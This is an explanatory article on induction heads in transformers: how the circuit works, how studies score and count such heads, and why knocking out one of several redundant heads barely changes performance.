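# Redundant attention heads: why transformers build several induction heads for one job

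## What is an induction head, and what does it mean for several heads to share its job?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It continues repeated sequences. When the current word has appeared earlier in the text, the head finds that occurrence and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, and the heads have since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by working out what their parts compute.

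Trained models usually contain several induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that every model it examined kept some ability to repeat a sequence even after the five strongest were removed at once. The remaining heads might be spare copies, or they might do related work that only looks the same on the usual tests. How much we can learn about a model by studying one head depends on which is true.

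### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it predicts the next token. Most later work on attention heads uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Attention layers move information between positions. In most transformers they alternate with MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately.

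An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. At position $i$, a head gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights, which sum to one, form its attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is the product of two learned matrices, one that reads from the stream and one that writes back to it. Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the attention pattern. The first turns the vector at the current position into a query, the second turns the vector at each available position into a key, and the dot product of query and key gives a score. A softmax over the scores yields the weights.

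An attention head's computation has two separable parts. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. For a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs. Two heads can have nearly identical QK behaviour but quite different OV matrices.

The output of the whole layer is the sum over its heads,

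$$y_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

and the residual stream at position $i$ becomes $x_i + y_i$. Textbooks usually describe the same step as stacking the heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly this sum. Heads in the same layer do not read each other's outputs. Later layers read only the total, in which nothing marks the part that came from any one head.

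### The induction circuit, step by step

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as a test text. The paragraph mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and the models in the paper split that phrase into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose such a model has read the phrase once and has now reached "urs" for the second time.

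In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has already acted at every position. At the first "leys", it attended one step back to "urs", and its OV circuit added a vector to the residual stream encoding that the previous token was "urs". The stream at that position now encodes both the token and its predecessor, in different directions of the same vector.

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "urs", its query encodes the current token. Its keys are built from the predecessor marks rather than from the tokens themselves, so the query "urs" matches the key at the first "leys", and the head puts most of its attention there. The OV circuit then copies the identity of the attended token to the current position, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "leys".

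Researchers abbreviate the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is "urs" and B is "leys" in this example. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so the circuit also works on names that never appeared in training. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

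The circuit needs two layers because the score a single head gives to a position depends only on the vectors at that position and at the one attending to it, and without an earlier head the vector at "leys" contains no information about "urs". Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which ordinarily never form induction heads, showed the same abrupt improvement in using context that deeper models show when their induction heads form.

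The two-head account of induction is incomplete even in small models, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents it as standard. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the heads' real attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. A perfect previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution, measured by the model's prediction error. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token preserved about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unaccounted for.

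Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's *position* to the second. A later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. According to the tutorial *Induction heads—illustrated*, heads of this type seem to form less easily because they require the model to move positional information and do arithmetic on it.

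### How researchers score a head

Tracing the circuit through the weights is practical only in small models. For larger ones, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence (prefix matching) and increases that token's logit (copying). Using random tokens rules out simpler heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly fit. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that writers often conflate the two definitions. A high score on the behavioural test in a model with billions of parameters shows that a head behaves like an induction head, but not which mechanism produces that behaviour.

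The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention that a head pays to the token induction points to. Olsson and colleagues computed it on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Later studies mostly repeat a longer sequence once, and many call the result the "induction score". If the sequence has $N$ tokens, the $k$-th token of the second copy stands at position $N+k$, and the token that followed its first occurrence stands at position $k+1$. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) accordingly averages the attention from the one position to the other,

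$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1},$$

with $N = 1000$, whereas *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses $N = 50$, the setting of a common software library. The score runs from 0 to 1. For a sense of scale, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the value expected of a random head at about 0.011, and found values between 0.87 and 0.98 for the top heads of eight small open models. There is no natural line between induction heads and the rest; *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for instance, draws it at 0.3.

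Prefix matching tests only the QK half of a head, so Olsson and colleagues use a *copying score* to test the OV half. They pass the head's output straight through the unembedding, keep only the logits that it raises above the average, and compute the attended token's share of that increase, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Because this skips all later layers, the score can be too low for a head whose output needs further processing. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helps to translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

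Many studies measure only attention and treat it as a measure of both properties, as *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) does. This is a large simplification. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both properties. It set each threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 51 heads cleared each one, but only seven cleared both. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that formed them, also got worse results when it measured only prefix matching instead of the whole head.

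A head can pass both tests and still do something else on ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" at the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. Others, which Wang and colleagues call induction heads, act earlier and signal that "John" has occurred twice. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that two heads of each kind score in the top tenth of the model's 144 heads on both tests. The essay suggests that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens offer no other pattern to use.

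For this reason, some studies also compute an *induction score on natural text*. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) collected passages from the training data in which a sequence recurs, and averaged the attention a head pays to the token an induction head would attend to. This measures the same quantity as the prefix-matching score, but repeated tokens in real text have grammar and meaning, and the head may attend elsewhere, so its two scores can differ.

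Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) use a different measure, *induction strength*, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images and the digits for labels that are reassigned for each sequence. The correct continuation is 0. Induction strength is the attention from the final A to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong one. A head that splits its attention evenly between the labels scores zero, even if it ignores everything else in the sequence. Induction strength values are not comparable with prefix-matching scores because there are only two candidate labels instead of dozens or hundreds of candidates.

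### Removing heads

Scores describe what a head does while the model runs normally. To find out whether the model depends on that head, researchers use ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. A *knock-out ablation* disables one head, or a chosen set, to measure what the model loses while the other heads keep running. A *keep-one ablation*, which Singh and colleagues adapted from work on pruning networks, disables every head in a layer except one to measure what that head can do without the others in that layer.

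Knocking out a head can have little effect even when that head could do the job alone. In an invented example, three heads each add 3 to the logit of "leys", the only rival token has a logit of 2, and nothing else contributes. With all three heads, the model gives "leys" a probability of 99.9%. Knocking out one head lowers that only to 98.2%, but any one head kept alone puts "leys" ahead at 73.1%. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained network and caution against relying on knock-outs alone.

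Results also depend on what replaces the missing output. *Zero ablation* substitutes a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and deleting it can cause damage unrelated to the information the head carries. They got noisy results with zeros and turned to *mean ablation*, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts. The average keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of texts matters. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always occurs twice in their original sentences, and an average over those would have preserved the clue they wanted to remove. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* applies the terms "zero" and "mean" to interventions on a head's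 attention scores instead of its output, so two studies that report the same type of ablation may have done different things.

In a full knock-out, later heads recompute their attention patterns without the missing head. Olsson and colleagues use a "pattern-preserving" version, in which they first record every attention pattern in an intact run and then force the model to reuse those patterns with the head removed. This isolates the head's effect on what later heads copy, but it hides any effect on where they attend. A previous-token head would look nearly useless under this test, because its part in the induction circuit is to steer a later head's attention.

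### Four things "redundant" can mean

Suppose a model has several heads with high prefix-matching scores, and knocking out one of them does little harm. At least four arrangements would produce that result.

The heads may show parallel redundancy, meaning that they are duplicates whose contributions add up, like the three in the invented example. Each head does the whole job at all times. If one is removed, the others carry on unchanged, and the damage grows as more are removed. The heads need not be equally strong. The heads that Singh and colleagues studied differ in strength, but the weaker ones together make up for the loss of the strongest.

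They may instead be variants that behave alike on most inputs but differently on some. Kissane and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, where one head in layer 5 responds mainly when at least two preceding tokens match the earlier passage, while another head in that layer responds when only one does. A score averaged over a single kind of text can hide this difference, and so can an ablation if the test text contains few of the cases where the heads differ.

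A backup is a head that contributes little until another fails. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that do not normally move the name "Mary" to the output but begin to do so once the regular name movers are gone. This change elsewhere in the network is called self-repair. It makes the effect of ablating a head small, so the small effect is weak evidence of how much that head was contributing before. Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing the other heads' outputs before and after the ablation.

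Finally, the heads may each carry out only part of a single computation. Under the attention superposition hypothesis, each head also takes part in several such computations at once. Kissane and colleagues allowed for shared computations by analysing the outputs of all heads in a layer together, so their method can detect a signal that exists only in the combined outputs. If the heads do divide a computation this way, a keep-one ablation should show each head performing poorly on its own, and there may be no simple way to describe what any one head does.

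Similar attention patterns cannot settle which of these arrangements a model contains. If every head in a group attends entirely to the same position $j$, the formula for the layer's output reduces, for that group, to

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{h} W^{h}_{OV}\Big)\, x_j .$$

When heads share an attention pattern, their combined effect depends on how their OV matrices combine. Each head might copy the token's full identity or a different part of it. The second is plausible because one head can carry only a small part of the residual stream, 64 of 768 dimensions in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. Some heads might also lower the logit of the token they attend to. Wang and colleagues found "negative" name movers, which attend to the same names as the ordinary ones but lower their logits, and Olsson and colleagues saw a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes well but have negative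 copying scores. On a plot of attention patterns, such heads can look just like the induction heads they work against.

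## How many induction heads do trained models contain?

Published counts range from a single induction head in some two-layer models to about fifteen in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Much of that spread comes from how researchers count. For one model with 128 heads, one study's measurements give 3, 6, 11 or 33 induction heads, depending on the threshold for counting a head. The evidence supports the looser claim that language models beyond the very smallest usually have more than one induction head, and that the strong ones are a small share of all heads.

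### The first survey

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, each from one training run, and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. The small models had one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, some with MLP layers and some without. Six larger models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest were versions of the small models trained on other data or models with the altered architecture described above.

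Prefix-matching scores in these models lie on a continuum. Some heads score far above chance, but others fill the range below them, and the high-scoring group is less distinct in the large models than in the small ones. The survey also gives no total for the large models. Its plots of head positions highlight only 100 of the 40-layer model's 1,600 heads. Olsson and colleagues deliberately oversampled high scorers, so the highlighted points overstate the share of induction heads.

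In a comment published with the paper, Scherlis reported that Redwood's two-layer attention-only models reliably formed induction heads, but often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. A transformer can evidently learn induction with only one induction head, although the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues trained formed several.

Published work on GPT-2 small mostly describes particular induction heads and doesn't give a full count. Kissane and colleagues compared two in layer 5, and Wang and colleagues identified the ones that help the model complete their sentences about Mary and John. Adding more heads to the list by induction score soon brings in other kinds, such as name movers.

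### Where the heads sit

In the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads form in the last layer. In models of five or six layers that also have MLPs, they are mostly in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the layers.

Other work on large models roughly agrees. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) places the highest-scoring heads of 12 models in the early-middle layers, and *FlexModel* (2023) reports several induction heads in the early layers of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In another comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum found them somewhat later in GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models, mostly from the middle layers onwards. One example is head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

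Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used a tool for browsing attention heads and found a wider spread, with induction heads across all layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model. Early heads often copy literally, while middle-layer heads match more loosely. One middle-layer head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Olsson and colleagues' examples from their 13-billion-parameter model show the opposite order, with a translation head in layer 7 and a literal copier in layer 21, so depth is at best a rough guide to what a head matches. Luger and colleagues do not say how many induction heads Haiku 3.5 has.

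The tightest cluster is in a model with multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that saves memory by having all heads in a layer build their keys and values from one short shared vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained such a model with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads. They detected five induction heads among the 192, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer, where they can all use the same compressed information.

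This result is better evidence for where the induction heads are than for how many there are. The five heads score only 0.19 to 0.25 for attention to the induction target, measured on passages from simple children's stories, and the paper does not state the threshold that separates them from the other heads. But its map of scores shows a sharp band at layer 12 and nothing comparable elsewhere.

The proposed cause has much weaker support. S and colleagues trained one model once and did not compare it with a matched model that used ordinary attention. They acknowledge both limits. Ordinary attention can also produce clusters. In Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models, the induction heads are all in the last layer. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found five induction heads in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, four of them in layer 8.

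### How the threshold changes the count

Xu's study shows most clearly how much the count of induction heads can vary. The test places a pair of random tokens, A and B, in a 256-token sequence that ends with a second A. Xu then measures each head's selectivity, which is its attention on B divided by its attention on an average other position.

The table compares two thresholds. The "above chance" column counts heads whose selectivity for B exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure at randomly chosen positions. Xu reports percentages, which are converted to counts here. Pythia and OLMo are families of open research models. OLMoE, a related model to OLMo, uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

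| Model | All heads | Above chance | At least 50× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the column. OLMoE has almost six times as many induction heads as OLMo by the looser standard, but only one more by the stricter. In Pythia 1B the count rises from three heads at 50× to six at 30× and eleven at 10×, with no obvious cutoff. The cutoff is clearer in OLMoE, where 30× and 50× select the same four heads.

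Removing all 11 heads above Xu's 50× threshold reduced Pythia 410M's accuracy on the test to zero, so the threshold isn't arbitrary. But the intact models complete the pair correctly only 1% to 5% of the time, so the counts describe heads in a setting where induction mostly fails. The test also offers only a single matching token, so a head that responds mainly to longer matches, like one of the two Kissane and colleagues compared in GPT-2 small, would probably score low.

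### How the test changes the count

*Copy-Paste Language Models* gives models a sequence of 64 random tokens twice and counts a head as an induction head if it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the induction target. By this standard, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 induction heads, while otherwise similar models with an added output component that copies directly from the context have four. The number therefore depends partly on whether a model has another way to copy.

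The length of the passage also matters, and the paper reports a separate count for each length. When the repeated passage grew to 1,024 tokens, one of the ordinary models predicted the second copy worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would. A count from a short test may not hold for a long one. The studies in the previous section use repeated passages of 25 to 1,000 tokens, so the same head could pass the test in one study and fail it in another.

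The number of repetitions in the test can also affect the count. Saanum (2025) showed a model a phrase seven times and compared four of its induction heads. One attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, a third to all of them, and the fourth to surrounding tokens. A score based only on attention to the most recent copy would miss the head that attends mostly to the first, and a test with a single repeat cannot distinguish that head from the one that attends mostly to the latest.

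Small details of the prompt can also cause a count to miss a head. Olsson and colleagues warn that some heads that match prefixes on real text score abnormally low on random tokens if the sequence lacks its usual start marker. But the choice between random and ordinary text may matter less in some models. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* found similar distributions of prefix-matching scores across heads on random and on well-formed input.

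Finally, the count depends on what qualifies as induction. Luger and colleagues' score counts only literal repeats, so it misses heads like the one that matches rhymes. Requiring a head to copy as well as attend makes the count much lower, as it did in the Llama model discussed earlier.

Assigning each head only one type can lower the count further. Xu took the 30 heads of Pythia 410M that ranked highest on a general measure of specialisation and labelled each by its strongest attention pattern. Only one was labelled an induction head. Screening all 384 heads for induction alone found the 11 in the table. Eight of those ranked below the top 30, and at least one attends even more strongly to the first token of the text, so it gets a different label.

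### Rankings are not counts

Many studies take a fixed number of top-scoring heads instead of setting a threshold. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) defines induction heads as the top *k* heads by prefix-matching score, where the researcher chooses *k*. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed the five strongest heads of each model. A top-five list has five entries whether the model has two good induction heads or fifty, and it gives no information about the sixth-ranked head.

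Taking a fixed percentage of heads has the same problem, because the number of "induction heads" then grows in proportion to the total by definition. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* uses the top 2%, which would be about eight heads in a model with 384 and 32 in one with 1,600.

Going further down a ranking of induction scores also brings in heads with other jobs. The same study examines function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In most of its models, these heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, though they barely overlap with the top 2%. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* removes random heads as a comparison, and draws them from outside the top 300 to allow for a long tail of partial induction heads.

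Rankings are still useful for choosing which heads to examine or remove, but they become misleading when a later reader treats the length of the list as a property of the model.

### Can the weights alone identify them?

A measure that used only a model's weights would avoid the choice of test text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes one for models with rotary position encoding. These models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between two tokens can vary with the distance between them. Bento's quantity $\rho$ measures how strongly a head's weights allow distance to affect that score:

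$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top}\,(R(\Delta) - I)\,W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $D$ is the set of distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. The numerator measures how much the rotation changes the head's content matching, and the denominator measures the size of that matching with no rotation. If $\rho$ is zero, the score between two given vectors is the same at every distance in $D$.

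An induction head has to recognise a match wherever it occurs, so it should have a low $\rho$. Bento compared $\rho$ with induction scores on repeated random tokens in four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if the two orderings were exact opposites, was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model had low values, all within the lowest 7% of heads in TinyLlama-1.1B but only within the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B.

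That is enough to shortlist induction heads but not to count them. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so its lowest 30% contains about 300, and the top ten are a small fraction of those. Bento treats a low $\rho$ as necessary for induction but not sufficient, because a head can ignore distance and match something else. The top ten is again a cut-off chosen in advance. The measure also covers only the QK circuit, so it cannot show whether a head copies what it attends to.

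### Does the number grow with model size?

Xu argues that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. At thresholds of about 50×, the models in that study, which range from 124 million parameters to OLMoE, have between 3 and 11 induction heads. These counts fit the table, where 1% to 3% of heads are above 50×, but they don't establish how the number grows, because the models differ in architecture and training data, and models with more parameters don't always have more heads. Pythia 1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia 410M but only a third as many heads, and it has 3 induction heads compared with 11 in Pythia 410M.

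Head counts also vary between training runs, which most surveys cannot measure because they examine one run per model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories mixed with a task of retrieving a codeword from earlier in the text, which is close to induction. The analysis identified four to six heads per run. These were in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the others. A difference of a few heads between two models could therefore be due to chance variation in training.

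The 13 to 15 heads in *Copy-Paste Language Models* can't directly extend Xu's series to 1.7 billion parameters, because the two counts used different tests and thresholds. For larger models, the evidence is mainly reports that induction heads are present. There is no good figure for how their number changes between one billion parameters and the size of current commercial systems.

Much of the data needed for a proper count is public. *Induction Mosaic* (Nanda) maps the induction score of every head in about 40 open models on repeated random tokens, but gives no totals. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for inspecting more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A useful count would apply one test at several thresholds to models of different sizes from the same family, ideally with more than one training run at each size.

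## Why does removing one induction head change so little?

Removing one induction head often changes little because the remaining heads, without doing anything new, already put the right answer far enough ahead. For example, all eight heads in the second layer of Singh and colleagues' two-layer network learn some induction, and removing any one of them lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

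### The task and the network

Each training sequence shows two labelled images and then repeats one of them without its label, which the network has to give. Singh and colleagues used 50 images of handwritten characters and five labels. The pairings between images and labels change from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot memorise them.

Fifty images form 1,225 pairs. Five labels form ten pairs, and the researchers kept two for testing, which left eight for training. Each pair of images combines with each pair of labels in eight ways, because there are two orders for the images, two ways to assign the labels and two choices for the final image. That makes 1,225 × 8 × 8 = 78,400 training sequences.

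The network has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Early in training, its accuracy stays at about 50% for a long time. Guessing among five labels would give 20%, so the network has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Then the loss falls suddenly and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The trained network also works on new images and the two held-back label pairs, so it has learned a general rule for matching and copying.

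During the sudden drop, all eight second-layer heads gain some induction strength: they come to favour the correct label over the wrong one. Head 3 gains it first and ends up strongest. To check that these heads produce the answer, Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points.

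### Knocking heads out and keeping one

In the trained network, removing any single second-layer head other than Head 3 barely changes accuracy. Removing Head 3 leaves accuracy at about 98%. On this evidence alone, seven of the heads look useless and the eighth only slightly useful.

Keep-one ablations, which switch off all but one of the eight heads, give very different results. Head 3 alone answers all but 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences correctly, which is also 98%. Head 2 alone reaches 75% and Head 5 about 65%, both well above the 50% expected from picking one of the two labels at random. In general, heads with more induction strength do better alone.

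So Head 3 alone can do nearly the whole job, and so can the other heads together without it. This is why Singh and colleagues warn against relying on knock-outs, which can make a component look uninvolved in a function it helps perform. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the problem to a common assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. That assumption is false when two components do the same job.

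In a further experiment, the researchers switch the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest: 3, 1, 2, 7, 5, 0, 4, 6. The loss falls at every step, and it still does if they leave Head 3 off and start with Head 1. Each head therefore helps even when all the stronger ones are already on. But the size of each step is a poor guide to a head's importance, because a head switched on late has little loss left to remove.

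Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, and the architecture supports this. The outputs of last-layer heads sum in the residual stream, and the unembedding is linear. Apart from any normalisation before the output, each head therefore adds its own amount to each label's logit, whatever the other heads do. The experiments show that these amounts mostly favour the correct label. A steadily falling loss is weaker evidence that the heads are additive, since eight heads that each handled different sequences could produce the same curve.

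Self-repair among these eight heads is also impossible, because they share a layer and no later layer could respond to a head's removal. Removing Head 3 leaves the outputs of the other seven unchanged.

Singh and colleagues trained the network from five random initialisations to check whether the result depended on the starting point. This gave them 40 second-layer heads to compare. Again, heads with more induction strength performed better alone, and the strongest could mostly solve the task. The published plots for these runs cover only how well each head performed alone and training speed, so they do not show whether the weaker heads could replace the strongest one in every run.

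### How contributions can add up while damage does not

Some invented numbers show how two groups of heads can each look dispensable. Suppose one strong head raises the correct label's logit by 6 relative to each of the other four labels, and seven weaker heads together raise it by another 6. Nothing else distinguishes the labels. If the total lead, or margin, is $m$, the softmax gives the correct label a probability of

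$$p = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + 4}.$$

| Heads present | Margin | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 12 | 0.99998 |
| Only the seven weaker heads | 6 | 0.990 |
| Only the strong head | 6 | 0.990 |
| None | 0 | 0.200 |

Removing either group halves the logit margin but lowers the probability of the correct answer by only about one percentage point, while removing both lowers it by 80 points. If the network sampled its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy would change in the same way. The groups' contributions add exactly in logits but not in accuracy, even though no head has compensated for another.

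Removing one head changes little because the curve is nearly flat when all eight are present. A small change in the margin changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of one half but only about 0.00002 with all eight heads, so the network can lose a lot of margin before its answers get noticeably worse.

The weaker heads look even less important when tested one at a time. If each adds 6/7 to the margin, removing one lowers the probability from 0.99998 to 0.99994. Keeping only that head gives a probability of 0.37, which is clearly above chance but far from solving the task. A keep-one ablation can therefore also understate the importance of a head that matters mainly as part of a group.

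*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports the same pattern in much larger models, for heads that do a different job. It studies vision-language models on images that conflict with their background knowledge, and removes the heads that promote the background-knowledge answer. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has 21 such heads. Removing all of them changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same whichever single head was removed. Individual removals still lowered the margin of the background-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7. PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model, depends more on one head, which accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect. In that model, only 35.3% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed stayed the same under every single-head removal.

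### Measuring how two ablations interact

A simple measure captures whether two removals do more or less harm together than separately. Let $D(A)$ be the damage from removing part $A$, meaning the fall in some performance measure, and let $D(A,B)$ be the damage from removing both parts at once. The interaction is

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

If the two parts contribute to unrelated things, the interaction is zero. If they work in parallel and either one is enough, removing one does no harm but removing both does, so the interaction is positive. In the invented example, it is about +0.78 when measured in probability.

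Parts in series have a negative interaction. A previous-token head and the only induction head that depends on it form a chain, so removing either one stops the whole circuit. Suppose this lowers accuracy by 80 points. Removing both also lowers it by 80, so the interaction is 80 − 80 − 80 = −80.

The sign is easy to get backwards because a neighbouring field uses the opposite one. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, note that researchers in explainable AI usually read a positive interaction score as synergy, where parts achieve more together than separately, and a negative one as redundancy. Those scores measure what a model gains when parts are added. Write $v$ for performance and $C$ for everything in the model except $A$ and $B$. The interaction of the gains is

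$$v(C{+}A{+}B) - v(C{+}A) - v(C{+}B) + v(C).$$

Writing out the three damages in $I(A,B)$ gives the same four terms with every sign reversed. Redundancy therefore makes the interaction negative when it is computed from gains and positive when it is computed from damage.

The choice of performance measure matters as much as the sign of the interaction. In the invented example, the interaction is +0.78 in probability but zero in the logit margin, because removing either group lowers the margin by 6 and removing both lowers it by 12. We should expect a large interaction in probability and none in logits from parallel heads that do not respond to each other's absence.

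The curve of the softmax cannot explain a positive interaction in logits, because logits come before the softmax. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers of GPT-2 small together with eight known backups, and the logit margin fell by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. This excess fits the active self-repair that Wang and colleagues had reported in this circuit.

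Testing heads in pairs can also miss redundancy among three or more. Suppose three heads each add 6 to the correct label's margin over four rivals. If any two are removed, the correct label still has a probability of 0.990, so every pair has an interaction of only about +0.01. Removing all three lowers the probability to 0.2. Gong and colleagues extend the measure to larger sets of heads. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related limit using a function of three inputs that depends on whether an odd number of them are on. All three inputs are needed, but several standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair.

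Finally, a measure that is already near its minimum can make the interaction negative even for heads that are not in series. For example, two heads might each add 3 to the margin in a model whose other parts lower it by 6. The probability is 0.200 with both heads present, 0.012 with one removed, and 0.0006 with both removed. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the probability by about 0.188, and removing both lowers it by 0.199, so the interaction is about −0.18. These heads add their contributions just as the earlier ones did, and only the starting point is different.

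This floor effect complicates a result in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. In separate tests, the study removed the five strongest induction heads, the rest of a larger group of related heads, and the whole group. In the four models where removing the five heads alone mattered, the damage from the two partial removals added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group. The study describes the two parts as overlapping heavily. But if each partial removal destroys most of an ability, their damages must add up to more than the total, because removing the whole group can't destroy more than all of it. This is true whether the heads are copies of each other or successive steps in one process.

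### The first layer is redundant too

The first layer of the network that Singh and colleagues trained has three previous-token heads (Heads 1, 2 and 5). To find out what these heads contribute, the researchers used two ablations. The pattern-preserving ablation introduced earlier here reveals only changes in what the second layer copies. The value-preserving ablation keeps the copied vectors fixed and lets the second layer's attention patterns change.

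| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2, 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The first two rows show that the previous-token heads mainly help the second layer attend to the right place, while the other five mainly help it copy the label. Help with copying is not part of the standard two-head account of induction, in which the induction head copies the attended token without help from an earlier head.

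The last row shows that the division is not complete. With values preserved, the network still gets 69.87% right without its three previous-token heads, but only 11% when the other five are also removed. The five must therefore carry some information that helps the second layer choose between the labels. Removing both groups lowers accuracy by about 58 points more than the sum of the two separate drops, an interaction expected of parts that work in parallel.

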